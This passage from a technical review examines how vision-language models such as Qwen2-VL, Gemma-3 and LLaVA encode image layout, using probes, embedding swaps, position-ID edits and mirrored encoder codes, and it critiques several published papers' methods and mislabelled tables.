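The strips appear at different stages in the two kinds of encoder. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the squares and the probability it assigned to the matching label on background tokens in the same column. Layer 0 is the input to the first attention layer.

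| Encoder layer | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy | Gemma-3-4B: background | Qwen2-VL-7B: accuracy | Qwen2-VL-7B: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 0.90 | 29.4% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 0.67 | 91.3% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 0.76 | 100.0% | 0.74 |

Gemma-3 adds position vectors, so its strips exist before any attention. At that stage they show only that tokens in the same column have similar position vectors, and the background tokens contain no information about the squares. Qwen2-VL uses rotary position encoding, and at layer 0 the probe does no better than guessing. The probe can read position from its tokens as attention mixes the patches.

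A further test separates a token's place in the image from its place among the squares. Cui, Prakash and colleagues made two layouts, one shifted left and one shifted right, in which the rightmost square of the first layout was exactly where the leftmost square of the second would be. A probe that knew only absolute places would have to guess for this shared location, which limits it to about 83 per cent overall. In Gemma-3 the accuracy was 80.8 per cent at layer 0 and 99.3 per cent at layer 10. The extra accuracy requires information about where the other squares are, which attention must have added. (A probe trained on only one layout did badly on the other, so absolute places are still in the embeddings too.)

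In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed visual tokens inside the language model for their row and column. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in the 13B version and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results don't show where the information came from, because the language model's own position signals already affect those layers. The probes on freshly projected tokens are better evidence about the encoder.

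### Swapping regions between images

A probe shows that information is present, but the language model might not use it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested this by swapping embeddings between two images. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second has red and blue swapped. The researchers took the embeddings for the second image's red square and the strip of background around it, and put them into the left-hand slots of the first image. They put the embeddings for the second image's blue strip into the right-hand slots.

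The sequence still had red on the left and blue on the right, in both slots and position IDs. But the encoder had computed the red embeddings with red on the right. When asked for the colour to the left of the green square, Qwen2-VL-7B switched its answer from red to blue. The new answer matched the position information from the encoder and contradicted both the slots and the position IDs.

This is close to a post-projector shuffle that swaps the second image's left and right tokens. The correct answer for that image was blue, and the model still answers blue after the swap. The shuffle has no effect here because the model gets the layout from the embeddings.

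Swapping only the squares' tokens, without the background, did not reliably change the answer. The background tokens therefore contribute to the answer, which fits the strips that the probes found. Each result comes from 100 image pairs that the model had answered correctly before the swap, so it may not describe the model's mistakes.

The pattern held with some exceptions. In Qwen3-VL-8B the swap worked only from the first layer of the language model onwards, probably because this model also feeds intermediate encoder features into its early language layers. In Pixtral-12B the swap had an effect only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, and the encoder seemed to contribute little information about order. Shuffling after the projector should therefore remove more of the layout in a model like Pixtral than in Qwen2-VL.

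*Reading Images Like Texts* replaced one object's embedding with the other's in photographs of two objects. The probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to the right answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858 on average. The paper concludes that one object's embedding is enough to determine the relation. However, the unchanged background may have supplied the missing information.

### Replacing the objects' own tokens

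*Grounding Isn't Knowing* replaced the visual tokens of two objects with an average embedding computed over many unrelated images. The model then had to draw a box around each object and, separately, choose the relation between them from four options. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where "wider" means that the replacement also covered a one-token border.

| Tokens replaced | Locating the target | Locating the reference | Relation |
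|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53 | 86.64 | 96.11 |
| Target | 19.60 | 86.32 | 94.79 |
| Target, wider | 2.55 | 84.69 | 89.74 |
| Reference | 84.31 | 25.57 | 95.77 |
| Reference, wider | 83.28 | 4.34 | 92.83 |

Replacing the target's tokens made it almost impossible to draw an accurate box but lowered accuracy on the relation by only 1.32 points. Replacing the surrounding tokens as well lowered it by 6.37 points, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.60. The tokens around an object therefore seem to contain much of what the model needs to identify the relation.

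The LLaVA-1.5 results add little because, before any replacement, the 7B model scored 24.82 per cent on the relation, about what guessing would give, and the 13B model scored 40.23 per cent.

The loss may also be small because a patch of average tokens still stands out from the tokens around it, so its location could reveal where the object had been. In a separate test, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* kept the original embeddings but blocked the text from attending to the object's tokens in every layer. This hurt the relation answers far more than blocking an equal number of random tokens. The model may therefore still get useful information from those slots after the replacement, either from the patch itself or from what nearby tokens pass into it.

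### Amplifying the order signal

Cui, Prakash and colleagues also tried to correct the models' mistakes on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They took the directions that their probes used to recognise positions and added them to every visual token. With the best strength chosen separately for each question, this corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes and 40.2 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's. Random directions corrected 13.1 and 9.6 per cent, respectively.

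Choosing the strength after seeing which one works inflates these numbers. Choosing it on some mistakes and testing it on others gave 18 corrections out of 52 for Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 9 for random directions, and 15 out of 62 for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 7.

It is also unclear why amplification works. In the paper's description, every token receives the same correction, which can't by itself make left-hand tokens differ more from right-hand ones. The correction might make the model rely more on position information it already has. The results suggest that the probe directions matter for spatial answers in natural images, but the swap is much better evidence about where the layout comes from.

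### Two sources for the same answer

A post-projector shuffle therefore measures how much the normal slots and position IDs add when the embeddings still contain the encoder's spatial information. If the embeddings are enough to answer a question, the slots and position IDs may add nothing, even when the language model could have used the order of the tokens.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers questions with either "left" or "right". It scores 95 per cent when it has the encoder's position information. Without that information, it can still work out the layout from the token order, and it scores 80 per cent. If the token order is also uninformative, it has to guess.

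| | Tokens in order | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder information intact | 95% | 95% |
| Encoder information removed | 80% | 50% |

The usual experiment compares the two cells in the top row, where the shuffle causes no loss. In the bottom row, the same shuffle lowers the score by 30 points. Removing only the encoder's information lowers it by 15 points, and removing both sources lowers it by 45. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses because each source at least partly compensates for the loss of the other.

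Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested a real version of the left-hand column. To remove information about order from the embeddings, they replaced each object's tokens with tokens from an image showing that object alone in the centre, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after these replacements. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
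|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

In most cases the models lost a lot of accuracy but stayed above chance. The language model was apparently reconstructing the order. When the experimenters swapped the objects' internal vectors in its middle layers, the answers changed to match, and the experimenters no longer had to move the background as well. Swapping only the objects' vectors had not worked reliably while the encoder's information was intact. That information was the dominant source of order, and the language model's own use of order became easy to detect only after it was removed.

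The replacement removes each object's true position from its embedding but introduces a false one, because all three embeddings now come from the centre of an image. In Gemma-3, the removal is also incomplete, since the empty background still contains added position vectors for the same reason that a white image does. Accuracy for Qwen2-VL-2B fell to 19 per cent, which is below chance and suggests that the replacement can also damage recognition. Token order alone may therefore support higher accuracy than these numbers show.

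### Two senses of "understates"

A common objection is that a post-projector shuffle understates order dependence. This can mean that it understates how much the whole model depends on the layout of the image. In the invented example, all 45 of the model's points above chance depend on layout, but the shuffle doesn't lower the score because the encoder has already used the layout.

It also understates the language model's ability to use token order. In the example, that ability adds 30 points when the encoder's information is missing.

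A model can have the first problem without the second. Suppose another model also scores 95 per cent with the encoder's information, shuffled or not, but only 50 per cent without it, even when its tokens are in order. The shuffle still understates the whole model's dependence on layout by 45 points, but it correctly indicates that the language model can't use the order. Repeating the ordinary shuffle can't distinguish the two models, because their top rows are the same.

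The position information left in shuffled embeddings affects how to interpret LLaVA-1.5's small losses in the previous section. The language model may be unable to use token order, it may be able to but rarely need to, or the questions may not require layout.

### Normal operation and unfamiliar input

One defense of the shuffle is that the encoder's position information is always present in normal use. If you removed it before testing whether a deployed model needs its visual tokens in order, you would be testing a model that nobody runs. The top row of the table is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to merge tokens or send them in a different order.

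I think this reply is correct for that purpose, but it supports only the limited claim that the usual order adds little on these questions with this encoder. It doesn't show that the model has no use for spatial structure. The same language model might need the order with another encoder whose embeddings contained less position information.

A shuffle can also exaggerate the importance of order, because shuffled tokens are unfamiliar to the model and their embeddings conflict with the new slots and IDs. Suppose the invented model scored 85 per cent in the top right cell instead of 95. It might have lost those 10 points because the slots normally supply useful information. But the embeddings might still be sufficient on their own, and the conflicting signals might have caused the mistakes.

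Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they blocked attention in a trained model. On a benchmark of visual logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 59.28 per cent when they repeated both the image and the question, and 56.82 per cent when they repeated only the question. When they included the repeated image but blocked it from attending to the earlier input, the model scored 55.93 per cent. That is only about four questions worse than with no repeated image, but they considered unfamiliar input enough of a risk to run a second control that needed no blocking.

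Redundant position information can reduce the accuracy lost in a post-projector shuffle, while unfamiliar input can increase it. Because both can affect the same score, the loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much a model depends on order.

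## Reassigning position IDs while the tokens stay in place

Reassigning only the position IDs changes only the rotations in attention, so it avoids most of the disruption caused by shuffling the tokens. But the effect depends on which IDs are assigned, and the largest published set of such experiments contains several results that need checking.

### Permuted, zeroed and constant IDs

The mildest edit permutes the existing IDs among the visual tokens, so every ID is still in use but belongs to the wrong token. A stronger edit sets all the IDs to zero or another constant. The offset between any two visual tokens is then 0, so RoPE no longer distinguishes a neighbour from a token at the far edge of the image. With M-RoPE, an experimenter can also edit a single axis. For a token with IDs (10, 20, 17), shuffling the width IDs might give (10, 20, 31), and zeroing them gives (10, 20, 0).

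Setting visual tokens' IDs to 0 changes the image's position relative to the text. If a system message before the image has IDs 0 to 9, the visual tokens share an ID with its first token and attend to text with higher IDs than their own, which doesn't happen in training. In their work on M-RoPE, Liu and colleagues instead gave every visual token the image's time ID on all three axes, which would be (10, 10, 10) in this example. This gives the image the position that a single text token would have had.

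An experimenter can also make these edits to the encoder's position codes. As derived earlier, permuting those codes makes the encoder compute the embeddings of a scrambled picture, which can damage its representations of objects. Edits to position IDs in the language model can't do this, because the encoder has already computed the embeddings.

### How far an edit turns each channel

RoPE turns pair $j$ of a query or key by $\theta_j$ radians per step, so if an edit changes the offset between two tokens by $\Delta$, the angle between their arrows in that pair changes by $\Delta\theta_j$. For arrows of length 1, the pair adds the cosine of that angle to the attention score. The edit can change this cosine by at most

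$$2\left|\sin\frac{\Delta\theta_j}{2}\right|.$$

RoPE splits a query of 128 numbers into 64 pairs, and its usual constant of 10,000 gives $\theta_j = 10^{-j/16}$. *PPE* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that M-RoPE in Qwen2.5-VL assigns the first 16 pairs to time, the next 24 to height and the last 24 to width. The table shows what happens to such a query when an edit changes an offset by 10.

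| Pair | Axis | Radians per step | Added rotation | Largest change in the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | time, fastest | 1 | 573° | 1.92 |
| 16 | height, fastest | 0.1 | 57° | 0.96 |
| 39 | height, slowest | 0.0037 | 2.1° | 0.037 |
| 40 | width, fastest | 0.0032 | 1.8° | 0.032 |
| 63 | width, slowest | 0.00012 | 0.07° | 0.001 |

Ten rows can turn a height pair by 57 degrees, but ten columns turn no width pair by even 2 degrees. You could scramble the width IDs completely in such a model and hardly change its attention scores. A model with a larger constant than 10,000 has even slower width pairs. (The change also grows with the lengths of the arrows, so a small rotation can still matter if training made those arrows long.)

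If changing the width IDs doesn't harm a model's performance, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores horizontal position. The evidence is better if the model interleaves its axes. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design so that every axis has both fast and slow pairs. If the axes take turns, the fastest width pair is number 2, which turns by 0.75 radians per column, more than 200 times as fast as the fastest width pair in the table.

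### Keeping the text's IDs fixed

An ID edit can also shift the position IDs of the text after the image, because M-RoPE starts numbering that text one above the highest preceding ID. In the earlier example of ten text tokens before a 24 by 24 grid, the question starts at 34. If the experimenter gives every visual token the ID 10 and the software renumbers the text, the question starts at 11, which is 23 steps closer to the system message. Under plain RoPE, the question's starting ID would change from 586 to 11.

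The position IDs of the question's words all shift by the same amount, so the rotations among those words don't change. But the shift does change their rotations relative to everything before them, and this could change the answer even if the lost layout doesn't. The experimenter therefore has to compute the text's IDs from the unedited image and keep them, including those for the generated answer. A permutation avoids the problem because it doesn't change the highest ID.

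Visual IDs can also overlap with text IDs. In one of several layouts that Huang and colleagues trained models with, a high-resolution image could share IDs with the generated text. They blame this overlap for answers that repeated the same text endlessly.

### Encoder and language model edits compared

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran these edits on the vision and language parts of three models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses rotary codes in the encoder and M-RoPE in the language model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Mono-InternVL-2B use learned position vectors for the image and plain RoPE in the language model. Mono-InternVL is a "native" model, which processes images largely inside the language model.

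The spatial tests were What'sUp, used here to ask which of four relations holds between two objects, and COCO-QA, which uses everyday photographs. Questions about object attributes from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, served as a non-spatial comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the edits labelled as in Zhang and colleagues' main results.

| Model and edit | What'sUp | COCO-QA | Attributes |
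|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no edit | 86.65 | 87.32 | 90.79 |
| Language model, both spatial IDs shuffled | 89.48 | 85.13 | 90.62 |
| Language model, all three IDs shuffled | 81.16 | 81.40 | 87.92 |
| Language model, all three IDs zero | 90.52 | 86.45 | 89.45 |
| Encoder, height and width shuffled | 8.99 | 34.93 | 85.85 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, no edit | 98.66 | 86.61 | 94.33 |
| Language model, IDs shuffled | 97.68 | 72.52 | 94.27 |
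| Language model, first ID for all | 97.81 | 69.47 | 96.42 |
| Language model, last ID for all | 0.00 | 41.86 | 85.54 |
| Encoder, positions shuffled | 12.31 | 23.91 | 95.84 |
| Mono-InternVL, no edit | 37.45 | 31.26 | 80.09 |
| Language model, IDs shuffled | 9.53 | 18.12 | 75.25 |
| Language model, first ID for all | 23.14 | 29.12 | 80.77 |
| Language model, last ID for all | 10.73 | 11.59 | 26.04 |
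| Encoder, positions shuffled | 22.47 | 16.32 | 72.79 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder edit lowered the What'sUp score by 77.66 points, while all but one of the edits in the language model changed it by less than 6 points. The exception, which also shuffled the text's position IDs, left a score of 2.92 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial understanding depends mainly on the encoder's position codes.

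These losses aren't directly comparable in size, because only the encoder edit corrupts the embeddings. The results fit the previous section's finding that the encoder is the main source of layout information, but the language model may still be able to use its position IDs when a task requires them. LLaVA-OneVision lost 14 points on COCO-QA when only the language model's IDs changed, so it depended on them for something.

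The attribute questions are meant to test whether the encoder edit broke recognition in general, but they may not test this well. LLaVA-OneVision's score on them rose by 1.51 points after the encoder shuffle, and it rose to 98.77 when every patch received the same position vector. Removing an image's layout shouldn't make attributes easier to recognise, so the model can probably answer many of these questions from their wording. Running them with a blank image would show whether it can.

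Mono-InternVL doesn't fit the conclusion well. On What'sUp, the language model shuffle lowered its score by 27.92 points and the encoder shuffle by 14.98, the reverse of the pattern in the other models. On COCO-QA, the two losses were nearly equal. But its unedited What'sUp score is only about 12 points above guessing, so its results are weak evidence for or against the conclusion.

### Mislabelled rows

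According to the caption of the main results table, starred edits change both text and visual tokens, "while others modify only text tokens". If that were right, the unstarred rows, which include all the language model rows in the table above, would provide no evidence about image positions.

The scores make the caption hard to believe. Setting all three IDs to zero for both text and image reduced Qwen2.5-VL to roughly zero on every single-image test, while the unstarred version scored 90.52 on What'sUp. If the caption is right, the model answers well when every word of the question has the same ID, and fails only when the image IDs are also set to zero. The results make sense if the unstarred edit changes only visual tokens, because the question then keeps its word order. When the starred edits left the time ID alone, the text still had its order on that axis, and accuracy on What'sUp stayed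 near 80 per cent or above.

The caption also contradicts the body of the paper, which describes the unstarred "last ID" edit as setting "all visual token positions" to that of the last token. So "text" in the caption is probably a mistake for "vision".

This reading doesn't easily explain one result. The visual tokens of a still image share one time ID, so shuffling the time IDs among them should have no effect. Yet adding time to the shuffle lowered the attribute score from 90.62 to 87.92 and the What'sUp score from 89.48 to 81.16. Perhaps the procedure mixed values between axes or included a few tokens next to the image. The scores alone are not enough to tell, but the code that Zhang and colleagues released may show the cause.

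Other labels in the main table are also wrong. What'sUp consists of two image sets, and the appendix lists scores of 8.47 and 11.00 for shuffling the encoder's height and width, an average of 9.74. The main table's 8.99 is instead the average of 11.38 and 6.60, the scores for setting both to zero. The main table also swaps the scores for shuffling and zeroing height on the single-image tests. These errors don't change the comparison with the language model, but the COCO-QA score for actually shuffling the encoder is 43.96, 9 points higher than the main table shows.

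### Scores below guessing

A model that ignores the picture and picks one of four options should score about 25 per cent on a balanced test, even if it always picks the same one. After the encoder edits, Qwen2.5-VL scored 9 per cent and LLaVA-OneVision scored 12. Losing all spatial information can't explain scores below 25 per cent, so either many answers were invalid or the models were systematically wrong.

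The scores for each relation suggest that Qwen2.5-VL gave invalid answers. With the encoder's height and width set to zero, it was right on 46 per cent of the images where the answer was "under" and on none where it was "left", "right" or "on". If it had sometimes guessed "left", it would have got some of the "left" images right. The simplest explanation is that it answered "under" for about half of the images and otherwise gave answers that the scoring didn't accept. If the valid answers were no better than guesses, a score of 8.99 implies that only about 36 per cent of the answers were valid.

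The 77.66-point loss therefore includes both spatial errors and failures to answer in the required form. If the model had been forced to choose among the four options, for example by comparing their probabilities, the expected loss could hardly have exceeded 62 points. Even a 62-point loss would be far larger than any loss from editing only the visual IDs in the language model.

LLaVA-OneVision scored 97.81 on What'sUp when every visual token was given the first token's ID, but 0.00 when every visual token was given the last token's ID. Both edits remove all differences in position between visual tokens, so the lost layout can't explain the gap. The edits do differ in the distance they put between the image and the text. Zhang and colleagues point to the practice of placing a small version of the whole image after the detailed patches, which would make the last position special. But if "last"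 means the last token of the whole prompt, the image would share the ID of the prompt's final word, and the rest of the question would attend to visual tokens with higher IDs than its own. The collapse could then come from position rotations unlike those in training.

### One axis at a time

Zhang and colleagues edited the encoder's height and width codes separately to test whether the height codes are used for vertical direction and the width codes for horizontal direction. These are the results on one of the What'sUp image sets.

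| Encoder edit | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, none | 43.69 | 91.26 | 100.00 | 83.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, height zero | 46.60 | 78.64 | 32.04 | 29.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, width zero | 0.97 | 0.97 | 35.92 | 54.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, height shuffled | 83.50 | 86.41 | 75.73 | 70.87 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, width shuffled | 48.54 | 47.57 | 92.23 | 84.47 |

As expected, shuffling width roughly halved LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on "left" and "right" and reduced it much less on "on" and "under". On the other image set, shuffling height lowered accuracy on "front" and "behind" to 44 and 40 per cent, while accuracy on "left" and "right" stayed at 95 per cent. That makes sense for photographs taken from slightly above, where nearer objects appear lower in the picture.

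In Qwen2.5-VL the separation is much weaker. Zeroing the width code lowered "on" from 100 to 36 per cent, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the effect on the other direction as "comparatively minor". Without width codes, the encoder's rotations no longer separate patches in the same row, which probably makes whole objects harder to recognise.

The single-axis edits in the language model are a useful check on the RoPE calculation. Setting the ID labelled "y" to zero changed no single-image score by more than 0.7 points, while zeroing "x" changed one score by 7 points. This is expected if "x" is M-RoPE's height ID and "y" is its width ID, because the width ID has only slow pairs. That would reverse the usual convention, and Zhang and colleagues don't define the labels.

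The "x" edit also raised the What'sUp score. Nearly all of the gain came from "left", where Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from a low 43.69 per cent to 68.93 per cent. The edit may have corrected a bias towards other answers without improving the model's spatial understanding.

### Questions about two views

MulSeT, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from simulated rooms, gives the model two views of a room and four possible answers. The tasks are to identify an object hidden in one view, find the object closest to a given object, and work out the direction of an object from an imagined viewpoint. Mono-InternVL was not tested on MulSeT because it accepts only single images.

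| Model and edit | Hidden object | Closest object | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no edit | 34.52 | 43.41 | 27.25 |
| Language model, all three IDs shuffled | 37.19 | 39.01 | 33.78 |
| Language model, all three IDs zero | 24.96 | 42.66 | 29.54 |
| Encoder, height and width shuffled | 22.47 | 36.89 | 30.71 |
| Encoder, width zero | 26.44 | 27.06 | 34.84 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, no edit | 22.38 | 43.75 | 24.67 |
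| Language model, IDs shuffled | 18.82 | 41.94 | 22.50 |
| Encoder, positions shuffled | 16.36 | 35.11 | 22.44 |

Encoder edits again tend to do more harm, but the models have little accuracy to lose. Removing the encoder's width codes improved Qwen2.5-VL by 7.59 points on the direction task. With 8,200 test questions across the three tasks, that gain is too large to be chance. It can't be better spatial reasoning either, so the edit probably shifted the model towards options that happen to be correct more often. Only the closest-object task, where both models start well above 25 per cent, can support much of a conclusion.

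### Models trained with altered IDs

All of these edits change the position IDs of a model trained with normal ones. Other models are trained with altered IDs from the start, so the resulting rotations are part of their training. mPLUG-Owl3, for instance, gives all the tokens of an image the same ID. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this scheme in *Circle-RoPE* and object that it discards the relative positions of patches and harms the model's ability to locate things.

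An advantage of sharing an ID is that a word is equally distant from every part of the image. Wang and colleagues measure the average deviation in distance between a word and the image's tokens. The deviation is 2.22 for nine visual tokens in a row under plain RoPE, 0.64 for a grid under M-RoPE, and 0 for a shared ID. Circle-RoPE is designed to keep this advantage while preserving the image's layout, by placing the visual tokens on a ring around the line of text IDs.

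Liu and colleagues point out that equal distances on such a ring don't produce equal rotations, because each axis rotates its own channels. They also prove that no single set of IDs can give a word the same rotation to every patch and still encode where the patches are relative to one another. The offset from patch $a$ to patch $b$ is the difference between their offsets from any given word, so if a word has the same rotation to every patch, the patches have no rotation relative to one another.

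They give the visual tokens two sets of position IDs, one for when text attends to the image and one for when visual tokens attend to one another. Each set can either keep the grid positions or give all the visual tokens one neutral position, which makes four combinations. The text's own IDs never change. They applied the four combinations to the released Qwen3-VL models, then trained new models with the same design under each combination. They tested the models on drawing a box around a described object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, or nine tenths in the strict version. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter models.

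| Neutral positions used for | Released model | Released, strict | Newly trained | Newly trained, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.1 | 56.0 | 86.4 | 28.0 |
| Text to image | 87.0 | 55.7 | 86.5 | 29.2 |
| Image to image | 16.3 | 0.8 | 85.9 | 23.9 |
| Both | 16.4 | 0.7 | 86.2 | 26.2 |

The released model could barely draw boxes once its visual tokens lost their relative positions. The language model's position IDs clearly matter here, unlike in most of the What'sUp results. Drawing a box requires much more precision than choosing among four relations, and Qwen3-VL's interleaved axes also make the same edit stronger. On four spatial benchmarks without boxes, the released model's average fell only from 49.4 to 47.0.

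But a model trained without those positions lost only half a point on the ordinary test. So most of the released model's 71-point drop came from disrupting positions it had learned to use, not from removing information it couldn't have found elsewhere. The encoder and the causal order apparently provided enough information for a rough box. On the strict test, the model trained without those positions still lost 4.1 points, more than the variation between the three training runs, but the loss was only 0.7 for the 2-billion-parameter model.

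The "both" row is, in effect, a controlled test of giving each image one shared ID. It scored 1.8 points below normal training on the strict test, so the objection to mPLUG-Owl3's design seems valid but minor, at least for these models. Their strict scores are about half those of the released model, and models trained for longer might make more use of exact positions.

Removing position from the attention between text and image did no harm in either case, and it raised the strict score by 1.2 points when the model was trained that way. In single runs with VideoRoPE and HoPE, two other versions of M-RoPE, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 9.1 points. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also supports keeping the grid in some form, reporting that LLaVA variants trained with two-dimensional RoPE did better on several spatial benchmarks.

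Position IDs may matter more for images full of text than for photographs. Huang and colleagues merged similar visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reducing their number by 55 per cent. An existing method gave the merged tokens largely arbitrary IDs, while theirs let each merged token keep up to eight of the original IDs, spread over its channels. Both methods merged the embeddings in the same way.

| Benchmark | Arbitrary IDs | Original IDs | Arbitrary IDs, fine-tuned | Original IDs, fine-tuned |
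|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, general questions | 81.50 | 82.28 | 84.92 | 84.73 |
| TextVQA | 37.60 | 73.78 | 57.66 | 77.14 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 19.58 | 66.16 | 52.48 | 76.79 |
| ChartQA | 18.72 | 67.08 | 49.60 | 74.52 |

The position IDs made almost no difference on general questions, but on charts they added 48 points without training and 25 after fine-tuning. Any layout information the encoder had put into the merged embeddings wasn't enough to read a chart, although merging may itself have blurred that information and made the model depend more on its IDs than usual.

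## Mirroring one position signal at a time

A random shuffle shows how many answers go wrong but not why. A left-right mirror is more informative because we can predict which wrong answer the model should give. Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's position code, the language model's position IDs and the token order separately, and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the image itself was flipped.

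### The answer that a mirror predicts

Suppose a photograph shows a mug to the left of a laptop. Flipping the photograph puts the mug on the right, and a model that follows the image changes its answer from "left" to "right". Cui and colleagues keep the original pixels and mirror one position signal instead. The model should then answer "right" if it gets left and right from that signal, and still answer "left" if it doesn't use the signal.

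The ablations by Zhang and colleagues had already shown that models need the encoder's position code to answer spatial questions. Mirroring that code tests whether changing it alone is enough to reverse an answer.

For an image with $W$ columns, the encoder mirror gives a patch in column $w$ the code for column $W-1-w$. Let $P$ be the mirror permutation and $\tilde{X}$ the patches with the pixels inside each one mirrored. A flipped image enters the encoder as $P\tilde{X}$. Because a mirror is its own inverse, the formula for a pre-encoder shuffle gives

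$$f(P\tilde{X}, E) = P f(\tilde{X}, PE).$$

The encoder mirror produces $f(X, PE)$, which lacks the real flip's mirrored pixels and leading $P$. The architecture therefore guarantees some agreement between the two, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows how much these differences matter.

### The encoder mirror and the real flip

The main test used 383 CV-Bench questions that ask whether one object is left or right of another. The models' vision encoders encode position in different ways. Qwen2.5-VL uses rotations, InternVL3 adds learned vectors, and Qwen3-VL does both.

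A model may give the same answer to a picture and its mirror image, so agreement with the flip should be compared with a baseline. The baseline is how often the model's ordinary answer already matches its answer to the flipped image. It would be 0 per cent for a model that always answers correctly and 100 per cent for one that always says "left".

Cui and colleagues also report results for geometry-consistent items, which are questions a model answers correctly on both the original and the flipped image. The correct answer reverses with the flip, so a model that always answers "left" has no such items. With two options, any changed answer on these items matches the answer to the actual flipped image.

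| Left-right questions, CV-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original image | 90.1% | 93.2% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Original answer matches the flip | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 46.0% |
| Encoder-mirror answer matches the flip | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| Number of geometry-consistent items | 327 | 344 | 244 | 186 |
| Of these, changed by the encoder mirror | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% | 83.3% |
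| Of these, changed by the ID-only mirror | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In the first three models, mirroring only the encoder's position signal produced the same answer as the real flip on 84.3 to 93.2 per cent of the questions, compared with baselines of 6.3 to 19.8 per cent. The same edit changed only 3.1 to 7.8 per cent of their geometry-consistent answers about up and down, so it did not disrupt all spatial judgements equally.

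The result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is less clear. This model answers "left" on 71.0 per cent of the original questions, although "left" is correct on only 47.8 per cent. Under the encoder mirror, all of its geometry-consistent "right" answers changed, but only 62.2 per cent of its "left" answers did. Some of the changes from "right" to "left" were probably due to its preference for "left". In the 7B model, 97.7 per cent of "right" answers and 92.8 per cent of "left" answers changed, and a preference for "left" can't explain the changes from "left" to "right".

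Cui and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They flipped the pixels but restored the original width positions of the patches and visual tokens, which left the content inside each patch and the token order mirrored. The models' answers then differed from their flipped-image answers on 84.1 per cent of questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4 per cent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0 per cent in InternVL3-2B. Their answers to the unflipped images differ from the flipped-image answers on 91.4, 93.7 and 80.2 per cent of questions, respectively. If the models had been using the mirrored patch content or token order, they would have kept the flipped-image answers.

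### Reversal or disruption

With two options, a model that loses track of the objects and guesses will choose the opposite side half the time. What'sUp questions offer four options ("left", "right", "on" and "under"), which helps separate a reversal from a random mistake. On What'sUp, the encoder mirror changed at least 99 per cent of the geometry-consistent left-right answers. It moved 94.9 per cent to the opposite side in InternVL3-2B and 90.6 per cent in Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 72.1 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other 27.9 per cent in that model went to "on" or "under", which a mirrored layout doesn't explain.

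A bounding box is harder to get right by chance. Cui and colleagues asked for boxes around objects described with the words "left" or "right", in pictures with a similar object on the other side. With the encoder mirrored, 57.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes matched the box it drew for the flipped image, up from 3.8 per cent without the edit. The model therefore often answered as if the picture were mirrored, but about a third of its boxes fitted neither the original layout nor the flipped one.

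Mirroring also damages fine detail. The Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy at reading a single printed word fell to zero. About a third of their readings began with the first letters of the reversed word, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for a control word. Accuracy on counting questions fell by 15.6 points in the 3B model and 18.3 in the 7B model, although a real flip didn't lower it.

### Half-grid shifts and random permutations

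If left-right answers changed only because the code was mirrored, other permutations of the same code should change far fewer of them. One control, a half-grid shift, swaps the codes of the picture's left and right halves. It still flipped 77.6 to 84.0 per cent of the geometry-consistent answers. In InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the difference between the shift and the mirror could have been due to chance.

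The shift reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the midline, so this doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant. But the shift keeps the order of two objects in the same half, and InternVL3-2B still changed its answer on 96.8 per cent of those items, compared with 82.6 per cent of the items whose order the shift reversed.

One possible reason is that the model answers from the object's side of the picture and ignores the reference object. Suppose a mug is in column 2 of a 24-column grid and a laptop is in column 9. After the shift, they have the codes for columns 14 and 21. These codes still place the mug to the left of the laptop, but they now place it in the right half of the picture. A model that answered from the mug's absolute position would switch from "left" to "right". Cui and colleagues didn't separate the use of the code for absolute position from its use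 for relative position.

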